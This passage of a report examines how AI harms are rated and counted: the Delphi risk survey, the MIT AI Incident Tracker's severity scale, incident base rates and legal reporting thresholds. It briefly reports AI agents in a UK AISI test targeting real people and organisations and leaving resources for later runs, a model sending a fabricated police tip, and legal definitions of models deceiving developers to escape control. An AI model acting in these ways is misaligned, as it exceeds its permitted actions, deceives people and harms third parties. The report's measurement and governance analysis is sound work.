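These probabilities cover more than sudden disasters, because the definition includes $100 billion in financial losses as well as more than a million deaths. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, because estimates of the yearly damage from cybercrime were already higher than that. One panellist, rating false information, treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years. On that reading, losses from millions of ordinary scams could add up to a catastrophe. The panellist argued that fraud worldwide already cost far more than $20 billion a year and that scammers were rapidly adopting AI.

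Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one of them counted only catastrophes that killed around 800 million people. The difference in definitions explains some of the gap. The choice of experts may explain more of it, since specialists in a danger often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

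#### Disagreement and convergence

The panel did not agree on what to worry about most. When all the experts chose up to three main concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks ranked first but were chosen by only 26.8% of them, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of the experts. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity.

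On severity, experts tended to agree that substantial harm was likely but disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and AI systems with conflicting goals, than about risks that have one, such as cybercrime.

The repeated rounds may not have brought these views closer together. Before revising their estimates, experts saw one another's comments and charts of the panel's answers, but the survey form was pre-filled with their previous answers, so leaving them unchanged took no effort. The researchers tested for consensus on which groups were vulnerable to each risk and which were responsible for it, and found it mostly at the extremes. They did not test for consensus on severity, and they published the final estimates without reporting how much they had changed since the first round.

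#### Checking the estimates in 2030

The study's estimates run to September 2030, so part of the forecast can be checked within four years. They imply that, on average, at least two of the 24 risks will reach the catastrophic level by then if nobody adds safeguards. If none does, the panel was probably too pessimistic, but how strongly that result counts against the forecast depends on how closely the risks are linked. Given the panel's estimates, the chance that none reaches that level would be at most 15% if the risks were independent, but could be nearly 80% if they tended to occur together. The researchers expect the risks to be correlated but did not estimate this chance.

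Even in 2030, people could dispute the result, because somebody would have to decide which deaths and financial losses were due to AI. Governments and companies will also have introduced some safeguards by then, and the panel's defenders could say that the higher estimates no longer applied. Until then, the ratings can change only if someone repeats the survey. The panel gave its answers eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the published figures don't show how much that attack would have changed those answers.

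## The MIT AI Incident Tracker's severity scale

The experts in the Delphi study used five levels of severity to forecast harm from AI. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a closely related scale, also running from Negligible to Catastrophic, to rate incidents that have already happened. A language model assigns the levels based on press articles and other reports in a public database. Of all the AI severity scales, the Tracker's comes closest to a working event scale, because its ratings cover a whole database and anyone can look them up.

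### From press report to incident record

The reports come from the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report. Editors review each submission and group reports of the same event under one incident number, so ten articles about one robotaxi crash count as one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, follows the database's rule. It counts one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident and treats any later lawsuits, fines or recalls as part of it.

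Incidents can differ greatly in size. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a father in Somerset who reportedly lost £140,000 to a deepfake investment scam. It also has a single entry for a platform used by scam networks with proceeds of $75 million.

Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Some of the events were years old, because editors also look for cases they have missed. After reading about manipulated election videos in Kosovo, for example, he worked backwards through the local press and found a group of earlier ones. The numbering had reached 1697 by September, according to the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*.

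### Thirteen kinds of harm

The tracker rates each incident separately for 13 kinds of harm. Ten follow a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University:

- physical harm, including death
- financial loss
- property damage
- disruption or destruction of infrastructure
- damage to the environment
- loss of privacy
- discrimination and other unequal treatment
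- violations of human or civil rights
- harm to democratic norms
- toxic or malicious content

The MIT AI Incident Tracker added three types of harm to its original ten: psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. It apparently added them after June 2026, since data exported that month covered only the original ten.

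The tracker's kinds of harm come from CSET, but its five severity levels do not. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) distinguishes tangible harm, such as a broken arm, from intangible harm, such as a child's distress at a violent video. Outsiders can verify that an arm is broken, but they may reasonably disagree about the distress. Hoffmann and Frase left severity to a future version of their framework.

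An earlier CSET taxonomy from 2021 did have severity levels, and it treated near misses like actual harm. According to the AI Incident Database, its definition of "Severe" included cases in which a few people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". The MIT tracker instead rates the harm an incident caused. One of Atherton's entries is a robotaxi that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. If it nearly killed someone, the incident would be Severe under the 2021 definition, but the tracker would presumably rate the physical harm Negligible. The tracker has no equivalent of the defence-in-depth criterion that lets nuclear regulators rate a near accident at level 3.

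### The anchors

Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, added the five levels and their criteria. He called the criteria "quantifiable" in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). The table gives the criteria as MIT researchers adapted them for the Delphi study and as Thompson presented them in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*. The tracker's own cut-offs may differ.

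| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Intangible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Minimal |
| 2, Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Limited or reversible |
| 3, Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or lasting |
| 4, Severe | 100 to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $100 billion | Systemic or irreversible |
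| 5, Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | More than $100 billion | Civilisational |

Raters who cannot decide between two levels choose the lower one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the top level of harm to democratic norms as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

The physical anchors depend almost entirely on deaths. An accident that maimed a thousand people without killing anyone would rate Minor, one level below the Substantial rating for a single death. Level 4's upper limit is 10,000 times its lower one, so it covers both a plane crash and a war. The financial levels are also wide. The scam networks' $75 million is roughly 400 times the Somerset father's loss but would rate only one level higher, Substantial rather than Minor.

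The anchors also equate a death with different amounts of money at different levels. One death or a $1 million loss reaches level 3, and 100 deaths or a $100 million loss reaches level 4, so both levels imply $1 million per death. Level 5 implies $100,000 per death. Mylius does not claim that a level means the same thing across different kinds of harm, and the Delphi researchers concede that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

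The tracker's levels were meant for comparisons within one kind of harm, which becomes a problem when somebody wants one level for the whole incident. The tracker's timeline, run by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, can chart incidents by their highest rating in any category, much as the nuclear scale takes the highest result under its three criteria. But the IAEA wrote those three criteria to work together. Taking the highest of 13 ratings also makes the result more sensitive to ratings that are too high. If each rating had an independent 2% chance of being too high, about 23% of incidents would have at least one inflated rating.

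### How the language model assigns a level

A company called Arcola AI built and runs the software. Mylius described how it worked in April 2025:

1. A language model reads all the reports on an incident, summarises them and lists the harms they mention. It also classifies the incident's cause and type of risk.
2. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of each harm. It sees only the structured list from the first step, because commentary in the original articles had led to mistakes.
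3. The software stores each rating with a short justification, along with a measure of confidence that depends on whether the reports contained enough information.

The stored justifications let an outsider find out why an incident got its level, which was impossible with the US terror alerts.

Each kind of harm gets three ratings, for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm the model infers from the description. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, a 2018 case that harmed airline passengers and crew has a 4 for direct physical harm, and a case involving warehouse workers has a 2. Inferred financial harm is rated higher on average than direct financial harm, so a chart that included inferences would make AI incidents look more expensive than reported.

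### How well the ratings match human judgement

Mylius's early spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents were rated one or two severity levels away from what a human would choose. Errors were more common for qualitative kinds of harm than for those with numerical criteria.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later, more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and rated each for ten kinds of harm, following the same instructions as the model. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a single set of ratings. The researchers compared the ratings from eight language models with this set.

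They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers' kappa was only 0.31, which means their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce.

Several models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other (0.31), and the researchers concluded that a language model can approach the reliability of expert review. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because 0.31 is a low score and a consensus usually removes some of each reviewer's individual errors. A model can therefore score higher against the consensus without being more accurate than either reviewer. The sample was also tiny and did not cover the three newer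 kinds of harm.

When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5. The tracker was using an older model, Sonnet 4. The researchers plan to reclassify the whole database with a new model and revised instructions, so an incident's severity level could change without any new information about it.

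The tracker's website says that the software agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, citing an article that was still forthcoming in late November 2026. Another page on the site, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, acknowledges that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which covers a similar tool, compared a language model with human raters on two topics, but had so few pairs of raters that it called the result a sanity check.

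### What the ratings look like

The tracker covered 1,600 incidents in November 2026. The most detailed published figures come from an export dated 10 June 2026, which contained 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were rated level 1 and ten (0.7%) were rated level 5. The other 322 were mostly at levels 2 to 4, although the export also contains some ratings of 0.

Level 1 is so common partly because it includes incidents with no reported harm of the kind being rated. A deepfake that humiliated a schoolgirl but cost nobody any money is rated Negligible for financial loss. An incident whose victims did lose money gets the same rating if no journalist mentioned the loss.

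The ten incidents at level 5 are harder to explain, because few AI incidents can plausibly have cost more than $100 billion directly. The tracker's threshold may be lower than the one in the Delphi study, the model may have counted temporary falls in share prices, or some of the ratings may be wrong.

The tracker records little harm of other kinds. In an earlier version of the site, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, only one incident had a rating above Negligible for direct environmental damage.

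### Combining ratings without averaging them

Researchers have to combine many ratings to find out which kind of harm is worst or whether incidents are becoming more serious. Averaging the levels can mislead because they are not evenly spaced. For example, an incident that costs $5,000 (level 1) and one that costs $200 billion (level 5) average to level 3, which covers losses of $1 million to $100 million, but their average loss is about $100 billion.

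Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, proposed a measure called AIH that was meant to use only the order of the levels. It works in three steps:

1. For each level, find the share of incidents at or below it.
2. Plot that share on the horizontal axis. On the vertical axis, plot the level's rank divided by the number of levels, so that five levels have heights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.
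3. Join the points, starting from zero, and measure the area under the line. A larger area means that more incidents are at the higher levels.

Here are three imaginary kinds of harm with ten incidents each:

| Harm | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Average level | AIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.26 |
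| C | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.38 |

For harm A, the line's average height is 0.1 over the first 80% of incidents and 0.9 over the last 20%, so the area under it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

A and B tie on AIH because they have the same average level. The heights in step 2 are evenly spaced, so the area always equals (average level − 0.5) / (number of levels). AIH therefore ranks kinds of harm exactly as a plain average would, and it relies on the even spacing that Vei and colleagues wanted to avoid.

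The shares from step 1 do respect the order, provided nobody turns them into a single number. It is easiest to read them from the top down:

| Share of incidents rated at least | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Substantial | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Severe | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Catastrophic | 20% | 0% | 20% |

C's count is at least as high as A's and B's in every row, and higher in at least one, so C is worse than both, however large the gaps between levels are. This comparison can't rank A and B, because B has more incidents at Minor or above and A has more at every higher threshold. Ranking them requires deciding how many minor harms are as bad as one catastrophe, which the ratings don't specify.

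*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* applied AIH to the June export and then proposed another index. This one counts the incidents at each level and measures how unevenly they are spread, combining the direct, indirect and inferred ratings. The two measures give almost opposite rankings:

| Kind of harm | AIH, direct harm | Average level implied by AIH | Zonoid index |
|---|---|---|---|
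| Toxic or malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Financial loss | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Physical harm | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Environmental damage | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

Environmental damage ranks highest on the zonoid index because almost every incident has the same rating for it, Negligible. The index does not depend on which level the incidents share, so it would be 0.462 whether all 1,498 were rated Negligible or all were rated Catastrophic. The paper warns that a high value does not mean greater severity, yet it suggests that the kinds of harm with the highest values may deserve closer attention. The share of incidents at or above each level would be more useful for setting priorities and much easier to explain.

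### What the tracker cannot record

The project tells readers to treat its trends as indicative. Reports are voluntary and vary in quality and detail, so a serious event can get a low rating if the article about it has little detail. Many harms never reach the database. Atherton told TIME that global reporting captures only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

The tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up across many events, and better reporting would not fix this. It can rate a company's layoffs if managers used AI to choose whom to dismiss (the database has an entry alleging that Meta did this unfairly), but it cannot rate a gradual loss of jobs across an economy, because no single event causes it. In the Delphi study, inequality and unemployment was one of only five risks given more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with practical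 safeguards. If such a catastrophe happened, the tracker might never show an incident rated Catastrophic.

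## Counts, exposure and base rates for AI incidents

The MIT tracker's ratings describe how bad each recorded incident was. To judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous, researchers also need to know how often incidents happen, and the number of entries in a database is a poor guide to that. It depends on three quantities multiplied together:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the record

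In this invented example, an AI system that gives medical advice becomes safer while the number of reports doubles:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harms per million uses | 40 | 25 |
| Total harms | 400 | 500 |
| Share reported | 5% | 8% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 |

Each use is 37.5% less likely to cause harm in the second year. The total number of people hurt rises by 25%, although the number of reports doubles. To see the improvement, an analyst would have to know both the number of uses and that people had become more willing to report, because there are 2 reports per million uses in both years.

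### Driverless cars, where the miles are known

American companies must report crashes involving driverless cars to the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo, whose cars drive more driverless miles than any other company's, also publishes its mileage. By March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas.

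Those are the company's own calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. That rate was 68% below the rate for human drivers. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

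According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the number of crash reports for all companies rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles.

Even this rate is uncertain. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers had to estimate the 2025 total from Waymo's share of the industry. They had two figures for that share, 49% and 68%, and used the average. Depending on which share is used, the 2025 rate could be anywhere from about 4.4 to 7.5, which is still below 9.4. The reporting rule also changed in 2025, and some of the fall may be due to that change. IIHS explains that under the old rule, a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash.

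The definition of a crash matters even more:

| What counts as a crash | Cars and period | Crashes per million miles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or property damage reported to the regulator | All companies, 2025 | 5.4 | *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* |
| Serious enough for a typical police report | Waymo, 2021–2024 | 1.3 | IIHS |
| Any reported injury | Waymo, to March 2026 | 0.71 | Waymo |
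| An airbag opens in any vehicle | Waymo, to March 2026 | 0.30 | Waymo |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo, to March 2026 | 0.01 | Waymo |

Comparing the first row with police figures for human drivers would be biased against driverless cars, because people leave about half of all crashes unreported.

Press reports are a poor substitute for mandatory ones. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news articles, with the collisions that companies must report to California. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). The paper also used each source to classify every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated". The two classifications matched in 15% of the months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, but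 no month fell in the corresponding phase under California's records.

### Deepfakes, hiring and hospitals

For most uses of AI, nobody publishes a measure of exposure comparable to mileage. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) considers the lack of such data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. He advises the project developing the phases.

It is unclear whether the denominator for deepfakes should be the number of fake files people make, the number of people who see them, or the number of occasions on which one could do harm. No register covers any of these. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used as a proxy the number of stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, had given to eight deepfake programs. A star is a kind of bookmark that shows someone was interested in a program, but not how many videos they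 made with it, if any. The paper therefore treats its deepfake phases as a description of reporting relative to the available tools, not of risk per use.

Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but calculating a rate of discrimination would require the number of decisions that AI influenced. Employers don't have to disclose when they use AI, and software vendors don't publish their volumes.

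Hospitals keep better records, but there are several reasonable denominators for an incident rate. Imagine that AI contributes to harming 5 patients in 10,000 hospital stays. During each stay, the software produces 300 outputs, and doctors act on four of them. The rate is 1 in 2,000 stays, 1 in 8,000 AI-assisted decisions or 1 in 600,000 outputs. All three are correct, but a vendor would prefer to report the last because it makes the software look safest.

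### The framework presented at ICML 2026

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, is an attempt to get something useful out of such patchy data. It compares two periods, usually consecutive years, and aims to establish only whether exposure and harm per use are going up or down. An analyst works through five steps:

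1. Write a monitoring question that fixes who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period.
2. Estimate the harm and the exposure in each period. An official count is the best evidence, followed by an estimate pieced together from partial sources, then a range from experts. Incident databases provide a minimum for the harm. If the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate.
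3. Divide the growth in harm by the growth in exposure to get the change in harm per use.
4. State how much confidence the evidence deserves. The overall confidence is that of the weaker estimate. The analyst also gives each number a margin, such as "within a factor of two", and a simulation shows how often the result would change within those margins.
5. Assign one of four trajectories, or "Unclassifiable" if the direction of either trend is too uncertain.

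| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: protection for those still exposed |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating: close monitoring | Receding: continue current measures |

The main application was to estimate the number of conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The researchers had no official count, so they relied mostly on figures from OpenAI, which had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From OpenAI's published charts, they estimated that 60% of ChatGPT's responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these shares to all chatbots.

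| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations in which the chatbot failed (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share that failed | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The result was "Mitigating", with medium confidence. That label had a weight of 59% in the simulation, compared with 32% for "Unclassifiable" and 10% for "Escalating". These weights depend on margins that the researchers chose by rough judgement, a factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure. With those margins, the 95% range for the change in the failure rate runs from a fall of about 80% to a rise of about 70%.

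The label "Mitigating" is a poor fit for a year in which the estimated number of failures grew by 1.6 million. The researchers say anyone using it should also read the underlying estimates.

Annual totals also obscure the change within 2025. According to the paper's inputs, about 51,000 Americans a week had such conversations in January 2024, and 60% of the conversations, or roughly 31,000, went wrong. By December 2025 there were about 365,000 a week, but 8%, or roughly 29,000, went wrong. The weekly number of failures had therefore returned to about its January 2024 level, even though the annual total had risen by two-thirds.

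This assumes that other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT, whose share of use fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years. OpenAI measured its responses on "challenging" conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones was probably lower. That would make the totals too high but affect the trend less.

The framework assumes that the same share of harm goes unreported in both years, so that the error cancels out when the years are compared. The assumption fails when the reporting rules change between the two periods, as they did for driverless cars. Of the five cases worked through in detail, driverless cars were the only other one to receive a trajectory, which was also "Mitigating". The researchers could not classify the trajectories of cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, or deepfake investment scams. For these harms, saying that the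 trend is unknown is more useful than publishing a rising count.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

Laboratory tests avoid the denominator problem because the testers know how many times they ran the system. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unsanctioned activity in 10 of 122 runs. In those 10 runs, agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had targeted real people or organisations. That share is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%, so underlying rates in this range are reasonably compatible with the result.

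AISI's *Incident Report* also gives enough detail to separate the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 7% |

The overall 8% is therefore an average that depends on which models AISI tested. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the figure might have been above 20%.

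The intervals are also too narrow because they treat the runs as independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Misconduct in one run could therefore make misconduct more likely in later runs.

None of these percentages is a failure rate for products on the market. The agent had open internet access and its safeguards were disabled, the task was difficult, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. Each run was also a long, autonomous attempt at hacking, whereas a typical customer might ask for a summary of a document. Multiplying 8% by the number of requests a chatbot handles in a day would therefore be meaningless. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The test did establish that the behaviour was possible under these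 conditions, which would have been important even if it had happened only once.

### Events that have never happened

The 44 clean runs by the other five models are compatible with a true rate above zero. If an event has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that gives at least a 5% chance of such a record is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 44 runs, this upper bound is 3/44, or about 7%.

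Waymo's record shows how much the amount of exposure matters. The company reports no crashes with a serious injury or death in either Los Angeles or Atlanta:

| | Miles without a driver | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.56 | 0.23 |

The clean record in Los Angeles is good evidence that the cars are in fewer serious crashes than human drivers are. The Atlanta record is compatible with a serious-crash rate more than twice that of human drivers, who would have had about a 29% chance of a clean record over the same distance there.

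To show that an AI agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each run, a developer would need about three million runs without one. At 10,000 runs a month, this would take 25 years.

No model stays in use for that long. Developers release new ones every few months, and the rule of three assumes that every trial has the same probability of an incident. A thousand clean runs give an upper bound of 0.3% for the model that produced them. If its successor has completed only 30, its own record gives a bound of 10%. The older runs are still relevant if the two models are similar, but how much they should count is a matter of judgement. AISI admits that it got this wrong. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

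Counting in years instead of runs gives an even weaker result. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so general-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without causing a global catastrophe. Treated as four independent trials, that record only rules out a yearly probability above about 53%, using the exact formula because 3/n is less accurate with so few trials. Astronomers can use the Moon's craters to estimate the frequency of impacts that nobody has witnessed, but AI has no comparable record.

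The rule also assumes that somebody would notice the event. If monitoring catches only half of all cases, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. AISI had no system for watching its evaluation as it ran, so it discovered its agents' behaviour when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Because harms can go unnoticed, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* calls its first phase "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warns against reading it as proof that no harm has occurred.

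### What counts as one incident

All these calculations require a decision about what to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists unsettled questions such as when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a model gives the same dangerous advice to 10,000 patients, counting it as one incident hides the scale of the harm, but counting it as 10,000 could outnumber all the other entries in the database. Nuclear regulators faced a similar choice at Fukushima, where Japan first rated three damaged reactors separately and later rated the site as a whole.

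The two largest public collections count incidents differently, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Software for the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news articles about the same event, but only within a rolling four-day window, so it may count an article published a week later as a separate incident. Editors of the AI Incident Database sometimes combine several related events in one entry. In spring 2026 the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and the database had 1,460, although they probably drew on many of the same sources.

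Such choices can create or remove a trend. When the researchers searched the OECD's monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. The increase fell from almost tenfold to threefold, and four cases are far too few to establish a trend.

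A single entry can also distort a total. The AI Incident Database had 21 entries on deepfake investment scams in the United States in 2025. A language model used those entries to estimate the number of victims and gave a range of 23 to 970,166.

The count and the denominator must also use the same unit. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in its July test, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, and treated the whole episode as one security incident. The correct share of runs is 10 out of 122, or 8%. Dividing 19 by 122 would give 16%, because some runs included more than one action.

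## Legal thresholds and escalation rules for AI incidents

The main European and American rules on AI incidents each set an escalation threshold, a condition at which a company must report an incident to an authority, rather than grading incidents by level. In effect, this is a scale with two levels, reportable and not reportable. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this formal notification from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.

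### Triggers and deadlines

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No, high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
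| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The same harms from one of the most capable general-purpose models, or a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the model's weights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Yes, for companies that signed |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control that does so; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
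| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, on a definition closely modelled on California's | 72 hours | No, starts on 1 January 2027 |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include those that employers use for hiring and police use for some investigations. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice specifies that deadline in days. In December 2026, this requirement and California's are therefore the only binding duties in the table. New York's start date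 is from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The reporting deadlines fit urgency better than severity. Both sets of European rules allow two days for a serious failure of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. A blackout can spread while officials wait for a report, but a quick report can't reverse a death. California likewise allows 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and 15 days when the harm has already happened.

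The European and Californian deadlines run from the day the company learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long detection can take. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at a security company, gives examples of delays from 2026. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company didn't detect it for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. Even if the false tip had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have given Anthropic until day 87 to report it.

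The same harm can be reportable in one place and not in another. Suppose a chatbot's advice leads to one person's death. A company following the EU code would have ten days to report it. California would not require a report, because the developer never lost control of the model and one death is far below the state's threshold for a catastrophic risk. That threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

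Those two figures equate one casualty with $20 million in losses, while the middle levels of the scale behind the MIT tracker equate one death with $1 million. California's threshold also falls at two levels on that scale, since 51 deaths would rate Substantial and a loss of just over $1 billion would rate Severe.

### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD cannot require companies to report AI incidents, but it has designed a form for reporting them. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria that any country could use for voluntary or mandatory reports. They started with 88 criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal for product recalls. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three sources. The other 19 fill gaps, for example by recording who submitted the report.

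Only seven criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date and country of the incident and the name of the system are optional. National authorities can make more of the criteria mandatory.

For severity, the submitter chooses from the OECD's existing terms (hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster) or enters something else. The form accepts more than one answer, which suits an event that is both an incident and a serious hazard. The five terms do not form a single ranking, since a serious hazard that almost became a disaster may deserve more attention than a trivial incident.

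Whoever reports an incident gives numbers only in answer to a separate, optional question about deaths, injuries, economic losses, compensation and the number of people affected. A company and a victim could report the same event at different levels, and without those numbers a regulator would struggle to decide which level was right. If the question were mandatory, regulators could assign the level themselves.

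### Eight criteria for escalation

A more elaborate proposal adds a third outcome to the law's two. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure for deciding whether an incident calls for an international response. An assessor applies eight criteria in order:

1. **Causation.** Did AI help cause the incident? The assessor records how confident the answer is, and discards the incident if AI played no part.
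2. **Scope.** Does existing law exclude this kind of case, as it often does for military uses? If so, the assessor discards it.
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
4. **Pattern.** Did earlier incidents within a set period have the same root cause? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
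5. **Harm.** Does the harm belong to a recognised category, and does it reach level 4 (Severe) or 5 (Catastrophic)? Both the categories and the levels come from MIT.
6. **Spread across borders.** Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others? The assessor considers in turn whether anyone can contain the incident, regain control, repair the technical damage and restore society to its earlier state.
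8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

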